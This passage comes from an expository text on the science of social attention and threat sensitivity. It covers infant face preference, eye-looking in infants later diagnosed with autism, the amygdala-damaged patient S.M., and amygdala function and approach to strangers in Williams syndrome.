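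The two experiments are broadly compatible on the learning system. Sugita's monkeys adapted their skills to whichever faces they saw, and the cortex of Arcaro's monkeys seems to have specialised in what they saw, as Morton and Johnson would expect. Humans may differ from monkeys here, since Reissland and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study in which people blind from birth had a face-selective area in the usual place.

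However, Sugita's and Arcaro's results conflict on the innate bias. The two-process theory could still hold if the detector works only in early infancy and Arcaro's team tested monkeys too late to see it. Human babies stop following faces preferentially in their second month, and macaques mature several times faster. But Sugita's monkeys still had a preference after a longer deprivation, so timing cannot be the only explanation. The tests and pictures also differed, and three monkeys is a very small sample. Sugita's result supports an innate preference that lasts without practice, and perhaps an innate ability to tell faces apart, which is much more than a detector for three blobs would provide. Arcaro's result allows for at most a weak or temporary bias that experience can override. Testing a third group of deprived monkeys repeatedly from the first days of life would help resolve the conflict.

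### Twins and infants later diagnosed with autism

Human twins provide another way to look for genetic influence. In *Infant viewing of social scenes is under genetic control and is atypical in autism*, John Constantino and colleagues (2017) tracked where toddlers looked while watching videos of people. The correlation between twins in how much they looked at eyes was 0.91 for 41 identical pairs and 0.35 for 42 fraternal pairs. Toddlers with autism looked much less at eyes and mouths.

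Heritability is the share of differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A common rough estimate doubles the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, which here gives 2 × (0.91 − 0.35) = 1.12, or 112%. A share cannot exceed 100%, so either the measured gap is too large by chance or some assumption behind the formula is wrong. For example, combinations of genes may matter, which would widen the gap because identical twins share all of these combinations and fraternal twins share few. Charlotte Viktorsson and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential looking to eyes versus mouth in early infancy*, studied more than 500 Swedish twins aged five months and estimated heritability at a little over 50%. That seems more believable, though it is for a different measure at a younger age.

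These figures show that genes contribute to differences in how much children look at eyes, but not that an innate detector exists. If every baby had the same detector, it would contribute nothing to heritability. Genes could also affect eye-looking by many routes, including alertness and how rewarding a child finds people. *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures*, published in January 2026, reports that different ways of measuring babies' attention to people do not agree well with each other, so a result for eyes against mouths may not carry over to faces against toys.

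One hypothesis is that autistic people lack the detector from birth, get too little practice with faces, and fall further behind over time. In *Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants later diagnosed with autism*, Warren Jones and Ami Klin (2013) followed 110 infants from the age of two months. Of these, 59 had an autistic sibling and so a raised chance of autism. At repeated visits, the infants watched videos of a woman acting as if she were looking after them.

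Thirteen of the children later received an autism diagnosis, and the main analysis compared the 11 boys among them with 25 typical boys. At two months, both groups looked at the woman's eyes about equally. The boys later diagnosed then looked at her eyes less and less, and by age two they did so roughly half as much as the typical boys. Children with a steeper decline tended to have more severe social difficulties.

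If the detector were missing from birth, eye-looking should have been low from the first visit, at two months. A decline from a normal start fits better with an early reflex that works and a problem in whatever normally takes over from it. Morton and Johnson place the shift from subcortical to cortical control at this age. Perhaps the reflex fades at the usual age and the child then has less reason to keep looking, as some theories of weak social reward in autism would predict.

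Still, the argument has a gap, because the first visit was at two months, when the newborn detector has mostly stopped affecting behaviour. Babies who never had one might have learned to look at eyes by then from being surrounded by faces. Tests at birth are needed to settle the matter, and the few that exist suggest the opposite conclusion. Elisa Di Giorgio and colleagues (2016), in *Difference in visual social predispositions between newborns at low- and high-risk for autism*, found that newborns with an autistic sibling differed markedly from other newborns in their preferences for face-like patterns and for movement typical of living things.

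A follow-up, *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, makes this look more like a delay than an absence. Newborns with a raised family likelihood of autism were shown a face with direct gaze and one looking away, and spent 47% of their looking time on the direct gaze. At four months, the same babies spent 58% on it, and the share had risen for all but one of them. Oddly, the comparison babies showed no preference for direct gaze at four months. Only about one in five younger siblings of autistic children is later diagnosed, so an average for such a group may be weak evidence about autism itself. Settling the question would require testing a large number of babies in their first days and then waiting to see which of them are autistic, which nobody has yet done.

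People can look less at others' eyes for reasons other than autism. S.M., a woman whose amygdalae are destroyed, rarely looks at eyes unless told to, and children with callous-unemotional traits tend to make less eye contact with their parents.

### How a small bias could grow

The usual explanation for how a preference as slight as 54.75% could shape a child's social life is bootstrapping, in which a small early preference leads to experience that strengthens it. A baby who looks at faces learns to read them, which makes them more interesting. Parents also smile and talk more to a baby who looks back.

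Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this feedback. If a baby has both a face and something else to look at for four hours a day, that makes 1,460 hours in a year. With no bias, the baby would spend half of that time, 730 hours, looking at faces. Suppose instead that the baby starts with the bias Khan and colleagues measured, 4.75 percentage points above half, and that this bias stays constant, grows by 15% each month, or shrinks by 15% each month. After *n* months, the share of time spent on faces is 50 + 4.75 × 1.15ⁿ per cent if the bias grows and 50 + 4.75 × 0.85ⁿ per cent if it shrinks.

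| Baby | Share on faces, first month | Share on faces, twelfth month | Hours on faces over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 50% | 730 |
| Constant bias | 54.75% | 54.75% | 799 |
| Growing bias | 54.75% | 72% | 898 |
| Shrinking bias | 54.75% | 51% | 763 |

The four hours and the 15% are invented, so only the pattern matters. A constant bias adds only 69 hours, while a growing one adds 168. By the twelfth month, the baby with the growing bias spends about 27 more hours a month on faces than a baby with no bias. The babies in the last two rows are identical in the first month but end the year 135 hours apart. A test at birth would find nothing unusual about either, much as Jones and Klin found little difference at two months.

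In this model, the rate of growth matters more than the size of the initial bias. This suggests that the newborn detector matters less than whatever keeps a child looking after the detector has faded.

The first row also weakens the case that the detector is essential. A baby with no bias still sees faces for 730 hours, because parents put their faces in front of babies without the baby having to look for them. That may be plenty for a good learning system. Children born blind, who never see a face, still grow attached to their parents through voice and touch.

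## Noticing social threat: S.M. and other people with amygdala damage

Being drawn to people is safer for someone who can also tell who might harm them. Social threat sensitivity is how readily someone reacts to signs of danger or hostility from other people. Much of the evidence on what happens when it is impaired comes from S.M., an American woman whom psychologists have studied since about 1990.

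S.M. has Urbach–Wiethe disease, the inherited disorder that can leave calcium deposits in both amygdalae. Her scans showed damage to nearly all of both amygdalae and perhaps a little of the neighbouring cortex (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995, *Fear and the Human Amygdala*). She finished high school, has low-average intelligence and does normally on almost all tests of memory, language and perception. Nobody knows exactly when the damage happened, but the deposits usually build up through late childhood and adolescence, so she probably had working amygdalae for several years.

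S.M.'s life has been unusually dangerous. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) report in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* that attackers have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and that she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police records support her account. She lives in a poor, high-crime area, which explains some of the danger, but she also has great difficulty spotting threats and learning to avoid them. She told the researchers that these events had left her upset and angry, but not afraid.

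### Fear in faces

The first major finding was that S.M. had trouble recognising fear in other people's faces. Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1994) reported this in *Impaired recognition of emotion in facial expressions following bilateral damage*, along with her normal ability to recognise who people were. In the 1995 paper, participants rated 39 photographs of faces from 0 to 5 for how happy, sad, disgusted, angry, afraid and surprised each person looked. The researchers compared S.M. with 12 people who had brain damage outside the amygdala. Her ratings of fear in frightened faces, and of surprise in surprised ones, averaged five standard deviations below theirs. Her ratings of anger were three standard deviations below, and the rest were close to normal.

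Six patients with damage to only one amygdala rated fear in faces normally, so one working amygdala seems to be enough to do this. S.M. had trouble recognising fear but recognised all 19 photographs of people she knew. Two of the six patients could read expressions but not recognise familiar faces, which makes this a double dissociation between recognising fear in a face and recognising whose face it is.

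S.M. still understood what fear is. She could describe what frightens people and how they behave when afraid, and when she sorted 28 emotion words by meaning, she put "afraid", "scared" and "terrified" together. But when the researchers asked her to draw faces from memory, she drew every expression skilfully except fear. She said she did not know what a frightened face would look like, and after repeated prompting she drew a cowering figure with its hair on end. Adolphs and colleagues concluded that the amygdala links the sight of a frightened face to what a person knows about fear.

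Ten years later, the same group found a simpler explanation. *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005) traced the problem to where S.M. looked. She rarely looked at the eyes, whatever expression a face had. This mainly affected her recognition of fear because the eyes are the most important feature for identifying it. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as anyone else. She must therefore have been able to connect a frightened face with fear if she looked at the right part of it. It is less clear why she could not picture such a face when she tried to draw one.

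### Why S.M. misses the eyes

Kennedy and Adolphs (2010), in *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention*, found evidence that S.M.'s failure to look at eyes isn't caused by disliking them or by not knowing that they matter. They tracked the gaze of S.M. and five other women of about her age while the women looked at 50 smiling faces. S.M. looked at the eyes first in only 15% of trials, compared with 74% for the other women. The eye region covered 22% of the face, so she was no more likely to look there first than by chance. Her second, third and fourth looks did not differ reliably from the other women's. Even when her gaze started just above the face, it jumped past the eyes to something lower down.

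In a second experiment, each woman saw the face only through a small window that moved with her gaze. Features outside the window could no longer draw her attention, so she had to decide where to look next.

| Share of looks at the eyes | S.M. | Comparison women |
|---|---|---|
| First look, whole face visible | 15% | 78% |
| First look, small window | 60% | 60% |
| All looking time, whole face visible | 36% | 64% |
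| All looking time, small window | 55% | 47% |

S.M. looked at the eyes far more once she could not see the rest of the face, without being told to. She evidently knew that eyes are worth looking at and did not mind looking at them. Kennedy and Adolphs distinguish between top-down attention, which a person directs deliberately, and bottom-up attention, which something in view attracts. They propose that the amygdala normally helps eyes attract people's gaze, and that eyes no longer attract S.M.'s gaze in this way, though she is still interested enough to look at them deliberately.

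This fits a brain-scanning study that Kennedy and Adolphs cite, in which healthy people's amygdalae became active when they looked at the mouth of a frightened face and then moved their gaze to its eyes. The activity seems to have come before they looked at the eyes, so it was probably not just a reaction to seeing them. But Kennedy and Adolphs were puzzled by how S.M. had learned that eyes matter if her gaze was not drawn to them. She may have learned it before her amygdalae were damaged, perhaps with help from the early bias towards faces.

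If S.M.'s problem is mainly with eyes, she should be able to recognise fear from other cues. In *Spared ability to recognise fear from static and moving whole-body cues*, Atkinson, Heberlein and Adolphs showed her photographs of actors in emotional poses, with the faces blurred, and films showing only small lights or strips of tape on the actors' bodies. Her recognition of fear was completely normal, as was that of A.P., a woman who had lost about 70% of her amygdalae and had no damage elsewhere. S.M.'s result surprised the researchers, who had expected her to fail at this too.

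An earlier patient had done worse, recognising fear in only two of ten body postures, while comparison participants averaged 6.5. But his damage extended to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and spared part of his amygdalae, so the results from S.M. and A.P. are better evidence about the amygdala itself.

### Trust and personal space

Noticing social threat involves more than recognising fear. In *The human amygdala in social judgment*, Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio (1998) asked three people with complete damage to both amygdalae to rate how trustworthy and approachable strangers looked in photographs. All three gave higher ratings than comparison participants, especially to the faces that other people distrusted most, so they were not just rating everyone a little higher. They judged written descriptions of people normally, which suggests that they knew what sort of person to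 avoid but could not recognise one by appearance. They may have missed something around the eyes, as S.M. does with fear, but the experiment did not test that.

S.M. also lets people stand very close to her. In 2009, researchers had a woman walk towards her from across a room and asked S.M. at what distance she felt most comfortable. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance*, a review, gives her preferred distance as 0.34 metres, compared with an average of 0.76 metres for other people. None of the 20 comparison participants chose less than 0.44 metres on any trial. When a male stranger working with the researchers stood unusually close while talking to her, she rated her discomfort at 1, the lowest score on a ten-point scale, and he rated his at 7. S.M. suspected that the encounter was staged, but the man knew it was and still felt uncomfortable.

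S.M. knew that other people need more space than she does and didn't want to make the experimenter uncomfortable. When the researchers asked her to place the experimenter where most people would feel comfortable, she chose a distance of 0.47 metres. That was still too close, but further away than she preferred. She knew roughly how much space people need, but lacked the discomfort that makes most people keep that distance without thinking.

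These results don't show that discomfort at close range is innate. An outside researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Amygdala found to govern notion of personal space* said that culture shapes how far apart people stand, and suggested that the amygdala helps people learn the local rules. S.M.'s case can't settle this because nobody knows how much she had learned before the damage. The amygdala is probably not the only structure involved, because *Personal space regulation is affected by unilateral temporal lesions beyond the amygdala* reports changes in patients with damage elsewhere in the temporal lobe.

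### Snakes, a haunted house and carbon dioxide

A person who misjudges faces might still feel afraid when a danger is obvious. Feinstein and colleagues tested whether S.M. feels fear by taking her to places that frighten most people.

The researchers first took S.M. to a pet shop that sold snakes and spiders. She had told the researchers for years that she hated both and tried to avoid them. In the shop, she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch the larger, more dangerous ones, although an employee kept telling her that they could bite. She also tried to touch a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and she said she acted out of curiosity.

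Next, the researchers took her to a haunted house in an old sanatorium, where actors dressed as monsters jumped out at visitors. S.M. led a group of five women she had never met, who screamed and lagged behind. She laughed at the monsters, tried to talk to them and frightened one by poking it in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, but said she was excited, as she would be on a roller coaster.

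Ten frightening film clips produced little or no fear in S.M., though she remarked that most people would probably find them scary. She laughed at funny clips and shouted in revulsion at disgusting ones. For three months, she also carried a small computer that prompted her at random times to rate how well 50 words described her feelings. Across 156 entries, she consistently gave only six of the words the lowest rating: afraid, fearful, scared, nervous, guilty and ashamed.

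Feinstein and colleagues concluded that S.M.'s emotional problem is largely specific to fear. But she reported little guilt or shame in her diary, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. Both emotions often involve other people's disapproval, which could be a kind of social threat, so insensitivity to threat might weaken them too. However, the researchers did not give the diary to anyone else, and many healthy people would probably report little guilt on a typical afternoon.

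S.M. can still be terrified. In a later experiment, she and two other women with damage to both amygdalae took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people briefly feel they are suffocating. Feinstein (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, reports that all three had panic attacks. S.M. cried for help within seconds. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), the women gasped, tried to tear off their masks and said the feeling was completely new to them.

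Only three of the 12 healthy participants panicked, and the researchers suggested that a working amygdala might normally hold panic back. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main finding. Six of the 15 people in the experiment panicked, and if everyone had been equally susceptible, there would have been about a 4% chance that those six included all three patients, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

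As they waited for the gas, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts sped up. The mask and the preparations did not make the patients anxious. They showed fear only after they had inhaled the gas, when the danger was inside their own bodies.

### Attention, caution and Barrett's criticism

S.M. can feel fear and evidently has a concept of it, so the amygdala cannot be the only place where the brain stores that concept or the source of every kind of fear. In Kennedy and Adolphs's account, the amygdala directs attention to potentially important things before a person has worked out why they matter. Someone without this guidance would miss social cues that require a quick glance, but could do well when told where to look.

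This explains the results with faces better than it explains her reaction to the snakes. S.M. noticed the snakes immediately and could hardly be kept away from them. Feinstein and colleagues point out that her heightened interest is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amygdala is essential for detecting what is important. They suggest that her cortex can still recognise a snake and her hypothalamus and brainstem can still produce fear, but the damage has disconnected them, so the sight of a snake no longer sets off the reaction.

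Both accounts may be partly right. The amygdala seems to help people look at the right things and to make them cautious when they see something dangerous. S.M.'s case cannot show whether one circuit is responsible for both, because she has lost nearly all of her amygdala.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who doubts that each emotion has its own circuit in the brain, thinks S.M.'s researchers have made too much of her fearlessness. Barrett, in *Patient SM*, an online note to a book on emotion, makes several objections:

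- S.M. recognises fear in bodies and screams. Under time pressure, she can pick out a frightened face from an array of other faces, and she can do it when the faces appear for only about 40 milliseconds.
- She seems to feel something like fear in everyday life. She stays within the law to avoid trouble, puts off going to the dentist because of past pain, and says she feels worried.
- Her brain has abnormalities outside the amygdala, including in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.
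- She has depended for years on the scientists who study her, for emotional support and for help with money. It would be worth knowing whether she is aware of what they expect to find.

In the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, Barrett concludes that "the amygdala is not necessary to experience or perceive fear". She thinks its neurons contribute to fear in some cases, but that they more likely act as a sentinel that helps people learn about threat and reward.

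S.M.'s researchers had already answered part of this. In 2011, two years before the carbon dioxide results, Feinstein and colleagues wrote that fear triggered from inside the body would probably depend on the brainstem rather than the amygdala. They have generally described S.M.'s problem as one with external threats, which is compatible with a panic attack caused by gas. The police records also make it harder to dismiss her lack of caution as an effort to please researchers, and a wish to be helpful would not easily explain why her first glance at a smiling face misses the eyes.

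Barrett's everyday examples are less convincing than the laboratory ones. A person can put off the dentist because treatment hurts, without feeling afraid, just as people avoid food that once made them sick. S.M.'s worry is harder to explain, because it does not fit well with a diary in which she always gave "nervous" the lowest rating. Her quick detection of frightened faces also counts against any version of the attention account in which the amygdala has to flag a threat before a person can notice it.

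Barrett is right that the amygdala is not the brain's fear centre, but her objections do not undermine most of the evidence on social threat. S.M. trusts untrustworthy-looking faces, is comfortable when a stranger stands unusually close and keeps getting into dangerous situations. Many people with similar damage are not like her, which is a more serious difficulty than Barrett's objections.

### Patients with different symptoms

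Adolphs and Tranel, in *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals with bilateral amygdala damage*, found that most of their patients had trouble recognising several negative emotions as well as fear, while some had no trouble at all. None had difficulty with happy faces. According to the review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, about half of reported patients recognise fear normally. Amygdala damage therefore does not always affect people as it affected S.M.

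Different genes, upbringings or causes of damage might explain this variation, but a pair of identical twins makes it less likely that they explain all of it. Both women have Urbach–Wiethe disease and damage largely limited to the amygdala, but only one has trouble recognising fear in faces. Barrett describes the other, AM, as showing no change in fear-related behaviour. Perhaps other circuits in AM's brain took over the amygdala's role, or her damage was slightly different from her twin's or came at a different age. If other circuits can take over, losing the amygdala can lead to difficulties like S.M.'s but does not always do so.

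Some patients in South Africa have almost the opposite problem from S.M. According to Caltech's *Studies of Brain Lesions*, Jack van Honk is studying one of the largest known groups of people with Urbach–Wiethe disease there. In several of them, the disease has damaged mainly the basolateral amygdala, which receives much of the information from the senses. The central and medial parts, which help set off bodily reactions, still work.

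*The role of human basolateral amygdala in ambiguous social threat* (2014), by Beatrice de Gelder, van Honk and others, describes a test in which patients with damage to the basolateral amygdala had to name the expression on a face while ignoring the body beneath it. They had great difficulty ignoring a threatening body. Barrett cites another study in which patients with this kind of damage looked longer than usual at wide, frightened eyes and had no trouble recognising the fear in them.

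*Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces* reports something similar in a patient called SF, whose attention shifted to frightened faces sooner than healthy people's did. When a frightened face was irrelevant to the task, healthy participants ignored it if it appeared for only a tenth of a second, but attended to it if it stayed longer. This is sensible, because a brief glimpse is weak evidence of danger, and reacting to every one would make it hard to get anything done.

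These results suggest that the basolateral amygdala helps judge whether a possible threat deserves a reaction and holds the reaction back when it doesn't. Losing only this part would leave the reactions unrestrained. Losing the whole amygdala, as S.M. has, would remove much of the reaction as well. This explanation depends on a few patients, and it doesn't account for AM.

The South African patients are hypervigilant to threat, yet they have been unusually generous in trust games, in which a player gives money to a stranger who may or may not return some of it. Failing to notice threats therefore can't be the only reason people give generously in these games. Generosity may also depend on how carefully a player calculates the likely return.

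### Monkeys with amygdala damage

Researchers can control where and when brain damage occurs in monkeys, but not in patients. Adult monkeys with amygdala damage behave much like S.M. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* describes monkeys with selective damage to both amygdalae that ignored threatening signals from other monkeys and approached unfamiliar ones sooner than usual. In an older experiment, high-ranking monkeys lost their status after amygdala surgery and became extremely submissive. This would be surprising if the surgery had only made them fearless, but they might have lost rank because they misread threats and handled challenges badly.

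In the wild, monkeys with amygdala damage die if experimenters leave them with their troop. S.M. has managed much better. Adolphs and colleagues suggested in 1995 that people can partly make up for the loss by reasoning about social situations in words, but noted that the monkeys' lesions may also have been larger or extended into other structures.

Dal Monte (2015), in *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat*, tested the attention account directly, using four macaques with damage to both amygdalae. Each monkey stared at the centre of a screen and earned juice by moving its eyes to a target at one side. A distracting picture appeared in the centre at the same moment as the target. It showed part of a monkey's face with a threatening, friendly, submissive or neutral expression, or a scrambled version of it. The more a picture holds a monkey's attention, the harder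 it should be to look away. Threatening faces held the attention of the monkeys with amygdala damage less strongly. The experiment supports Kennedy and Adolphs's idea without relying on reported feelings.

Damage in infancy has a different effect. According to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, monkeys given amygdala lesions at two weeks old grimaced and screamed more than other monkeys during social encounters, and seemed more afraid of their companions. So the circuits that produce social fear must lie at least partly outside the amygdala, or be able to develop without it. A young monkey may need its amygdala to learn which companions are safe, and may otherwise keep treating all of them as dangerous.

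S.M. resembles the monkeys lesioned as adults more than those lesioned as infants, which fits the estimate that her damage came in late childhood or adolescence. The South African patients and the monkeys lesioned as infants both suggest that the amygdala can reduce social fear as well as increase it. The brain seems to have some defensive reactions that work without the amygdala, and the amygdala helps control when other people trigger them. Sensitivity to social threat therefore probably doesn't depend on a single detector that a lesion removes.

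### Wary of nobody, but still warm

Over years of studying S.M., Adolphs noticed that she is almost too friendly and can come closer than other people would like, according to HospiMedica's *fMRI reveals brain region responsible for sense of personal space*. She enjoys company, laughs easily and feels anger, sadness and disgust. In *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein and colleagues report that two experienced clinical psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition found her resilient, and even "heroic", in how she had dealt with adversity.

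S.M. also seems to care what happens to other people. Barrett notes that she has gone out in a storm to help a frightened friend and has called the police when others were in danger. She has been the victim of many crimes but has never been convicted of one. Marsh lists close parallels between amygdala damage and psychopathy on laboratory tests of fear, such as sweating little when expecting something unpleasant. But by these accounts S.M. is not callous, which suggests that a weak response to threat is not enough to make someone so.

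Noticing threat and caring about others therefore seem to depend on at least partly different things. The evidence that S.M. has trouble noticing threat is much better than the evidence that she cares about others, since researchers measured her distance from strangers with a laser but know of her kindness mostly from stories. Her case also cannot show whether a child without amygdalae would learn to care about other people, because she may have learned to before she lost hers.

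## Approaching strangers: low social fear or high social reward in Williams syndrome

Like S.M., people with Williams syndrome often walk up to strangers without hesitation, but many are terrified of loud noises, injections or thunderstorms. If a lack of fear explains their friendliness, it must be specific to people. Or they may be as wary of people as anyone else, but enjoy company so much that wariness rarely stops them.

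### The social profile

People with Williams syndrome are friendly from an early age. The Salk Institute's *Are There "Social Behavior" Genes?* (2003) describes a drive to greet and interact with strangers that develops differently from the sociability of typical children and children with other developmental disorders.

Eye-tracking studies cited in *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome* found that people with the syndrome also look at faces for longer than other people do. They don't seem to be drawn to the eyes in particular, though. *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* cites evidence that they turn towards the eyes less than typical people do, and that eye contact produces less bodily arousal in them.

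People with Williams syndrome often respond warmly to distress. In 2016, Plesa Skwerer and Tager-Flusberg had an experimenter pretend to have a hurt knee, and young children with Williams syndrome comforted the experimenter more than typical children or children with Down syndrome did. Foti, Costanzo and colleagues (2024), in *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness*, point out that the same children were less helpful than typical children when the experimenter asked for help folding a toy tunnel, which took more thought and coordination. The comforting is hard to interpret, because a child who loves contact might comfort someone to get close to them, without being especially moved by their pain.

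This friendliness can be dangerous. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* describes an experiment in which people with Williams syndrome chose to approach untrustworthy-looking faces significantly more than others their age did. They reportedly do the same in everyday life.

People with Williams syndrome are mostly anxious about things other than social situations. Reeve and Porter (2025), in *Anxiety in Young Children with Williams Syndrome*, report that 45% to 65% of people with the syndrome have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. Phobias and generalised anxiety are common, but social phobia is less common. In one study they describe, 37 of 45 children aged 4 to 13 had an anxiety disorder, and the most common phobia was of loud noises.

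Some of these fears may have ordinary causes. Many people with Williams syndrome have painfully sensitive hearing, and many spend a lot of time in hospitals because of heart disease. A child who has had dozens of blood tests may fear needles for that reason alone.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the approach to strangers:

- **Low social fear.** Strangers don't set off the usual wariness. People with the syndrome should react weakly to threatening faces, but normally or strongly to other dangers.
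- **High social reward.** Company, or perhaps a smile, is unusually pleasant. They should react strongly to happy faces, seek out friends as well as strangers, and work or learn better when the reward is social.
- **Weak inhibition.** The frontal lobes fail to restrain an impulse to approach that most people also have. Those with the syndrome should know whom to avoid but approach them anyway, and should struggle to hold back other responses too.
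- **Sticky attention.** Faces capture their attention and they have trouble looking away. This should happen whatever expression a face has.

Approaching strangers does not by itself show whether a person with Williams syndrome has less social fear or finds company more rewarding. Suppose, for illustration, that willingness to approach someone equals the appeal of company minus wariness of that person. Either greater appeal or less wariness would then increase it.

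| | Friend | Smiling stranger | Angry stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Half the wariness | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Twice the appeal | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

Halving the wariness or doubling the appeal would make the angry stranger worth approaching. Researchers can tell which has changed only from behaviour towards the friend, who caused no wariness to begin with, so only greater appeal would make the friend more worth approaching. Most experiments have used pictures of strangers, so researchers have had to look for the difference in brain activity, ratings and attention instead.

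### Brain responses to faces and scenes

Much of the support for the low-fear explanation came from a 2005 brain-scanning study by Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg, Karen Berman and colleagues. Participants matched pictures of angry or frightened faces, and pictures of threatening scenes without people. Compared with healthy participants, those with Williams syndrome had a weaker amygdala response to the faces and a stronger one to the scenes. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health, where the team worked, all 13 participants with the syndrome had been selected for normal intelligence. Intellectual disability therefore can't explain the result, but normal intelligence is unusual among people with Williams syndrome.

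S.M. approached snakes as eagerly as people. In Williams syndrome, by contrast, the amygdala evidently works and reacts strongly to some dangers, so a general loss of amygdala function would not explain why people with the syndrome approach strangers.

The scans also showed unusual activity in the frontal lobes. The orbitofrontal cortex responded differently to faces than to scenes in healthy participants, but not in those with Williams syndrome. Matching the faces was harder than matching the scenes, so difficulty might have affected the comparison. *Williams syndrome hypersociability* (Capitão, Sampaio and colleagues, 2011) describes a follow-up in which Karen Muñoz and others gave the same participants a more demanding task. In those with Williams syndrome, the amygdala still reacted more strongly than usual to unpleasant non-social pictures, however hard the task was. Frontal activity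 changed with the difficulty in healthy participants, but not in those with Williams syndrome.

Haas, Mills and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic influences on sociability*, tested happy faces as well as frightened ones. Participants with Williams syndrome had a stronger amygdala response than comparison participants to happy faces, and a weak or absent response to frightened ones. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity were consistent with this. A general increase or decrease in the amygdala's response to faces cannot explain both results. Haas and colleagues suggest that different parts of the amygdala, with different social functions, have developed abnormally.

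The result supports high social reward as well as low social fear, but a strong amygdala response to a happy face does not prove that someone enjoys seeing it. The amygdala could respond because the smile is important to the person, even if they don't find it especially pleasant.

Another study found a weaker response to faces more generally. In *Amygdala response to faces parallels social behavior in Williams syndrome* (2009), 17 people with the syndrome had to tell faces apart, and their amygdalae did not become noticeably more active. The amygdalae of 17 healthy people of the same age did, as did those of 17 typical children aged eight or nine. The children's results make it less likely that slower mental development explains the difference.

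If a less responsive amygdala causes people to approach strangers, those with the least responsive amygdalae should approach strangers most. In *Individual differences in social behavior predict amygdala response to fearful facial expressions*, Haas, Hoeft and colleagues (2010) tested this in 12 adults with Williams syndrome. Parents rated how readily their adult children approached strangers and how sociable and empathic they were in general. The adults then judged whether faces were male or female while in a scanner, without being asked about the faces' expressions. Those whose left amygdala responded least to frightened faces, compared with neutral ones, were rated the most likely to approach strangers. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

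That figure is almost certainly too high. It comes from the point in the amygdala where the relationship was strongest, and choosing the strongest of many points exaggerates a correlation, especially with only 12 people. The researchers also found no significant relationship between empathic sociability and the response to emotional faces, but 12 people were too few to rule one out, and at its strongest point the relationship explained about half of the variation.

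Haas and colleagues compared approach to strangers only with the response to frightened faces, and did not check whether the response to happy faces would predict it equally well. The experiment therefore supports a link between low social fear and approaching strangers, but it does not test whether low fear explains the behavior better than high social reward does.

### Comparisons with outgoing people

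Most of these studies compared people with Williams syndrome to typical people, who are on average less sociable. A difference between the groups might therefore reflect sociability in general rather than the syndrome. Thornton-Wells, Avery and Blackford (2011), in *Using novel control groups to dissect the amygdala's role in Williams syndrome*, addressed this by choosing comparison participants for their temperament. One group was unusually outgoing, and the other had strong fears of things other than people.

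When participants with Williams syndrome looked at social pictures, their amygdala response was no weaker than the outgoing group's and was in proportion to how sociable they were. But pictures of non-social threats such as spiders, an example from Vanderbilt University's *Focus of fear in Williams syndrome* (2011), produced a stronger response in them than in the fearful group. So the strong reaction to non-social threats seems characteristic of the syndrome, whereas the weak reaction to faces may be common in very sociable people.

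This weakens the claim that the deletion damages a special mechanism for social fear, but people could still approach strangers because they have little social fear. Perhaps a less reactive amygdala makes anyone outgoing, and Williams syndrome is one of its causes. Being outgoing could also make the amygdala less reactive, since someone who enjoys talking to strangers will meet hundreds of them, most of them harmless, and may gradually stop reacting to unfamiliar faces. A scan of an adult can't distinguish these possibilities.

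The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Muñoz's team scanned the same people as Meyer-Lindenberg's, and the 12 adults in the 2010 experiment had taken part in earlier studies by Haas's group. Measurements of amygdala size haven't helped much, since Capitão and colleagues report that they are inconsistent.

### Ratings, attention and self-control

A simpler way to study approach is to show people photographs and ask whom they would like to talk to. The results conflict:

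- Two studies used photographs of people with natural expressions, some of whom looked trustworthy and others not. Participants with Williams syndrome rated the faces as more approachable than comparison participants did.
- Elisa Frigerio and others used faces with clear emotions. Participants with the syndrome rated happy faces as more approachable than other people did, and negative faces as *less* approachable.
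- Capitão and colleagues found no difference at all. Their 15 participants with Williams syndrome, aged 9 to 21, rated 60 photographs much as typical people of the same age or the same mental age did.

Low social fear doesn't easily explain the results of Frigerio's team, because someone who felt no such fear should find an angry face more approachable than other people do, not less. An especially strong liking for smiles fits better. Low fear might still matter with natural expressions, which lack a clear sign to stay away. This could explain why the first two studies had different results, but nobody seems to have tested it by showing both kinds of photograph to the same people.

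Before the ratings, Capitão and colleagues asked their participants to name the expressions. Those with Williams syndrome identified 63% of frightened faces, compared with 91% for people of the same age and 85% for those of the same mental age. They were also worse at identifying sad and neutral faces, but did as well as the others with angry ones. Capitão and colleagues conclude that people with the syndrome can recognise a direct social threat. This may overstate their ability, because the participants with the syndrome also tended to wrongly call other faces angry, and a tendency to answer "angry" would raise their score on angry faces.

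*I see happy people* reports that angry faces produced less bodily arousal in people with Williams syndrome than in either typical people or others with intellectual disabilities. Happy faces produced about the same arousal in all three groups. People with the syndrome may therefore recognise anger without feeling the arousal that would make most people keep their distance.

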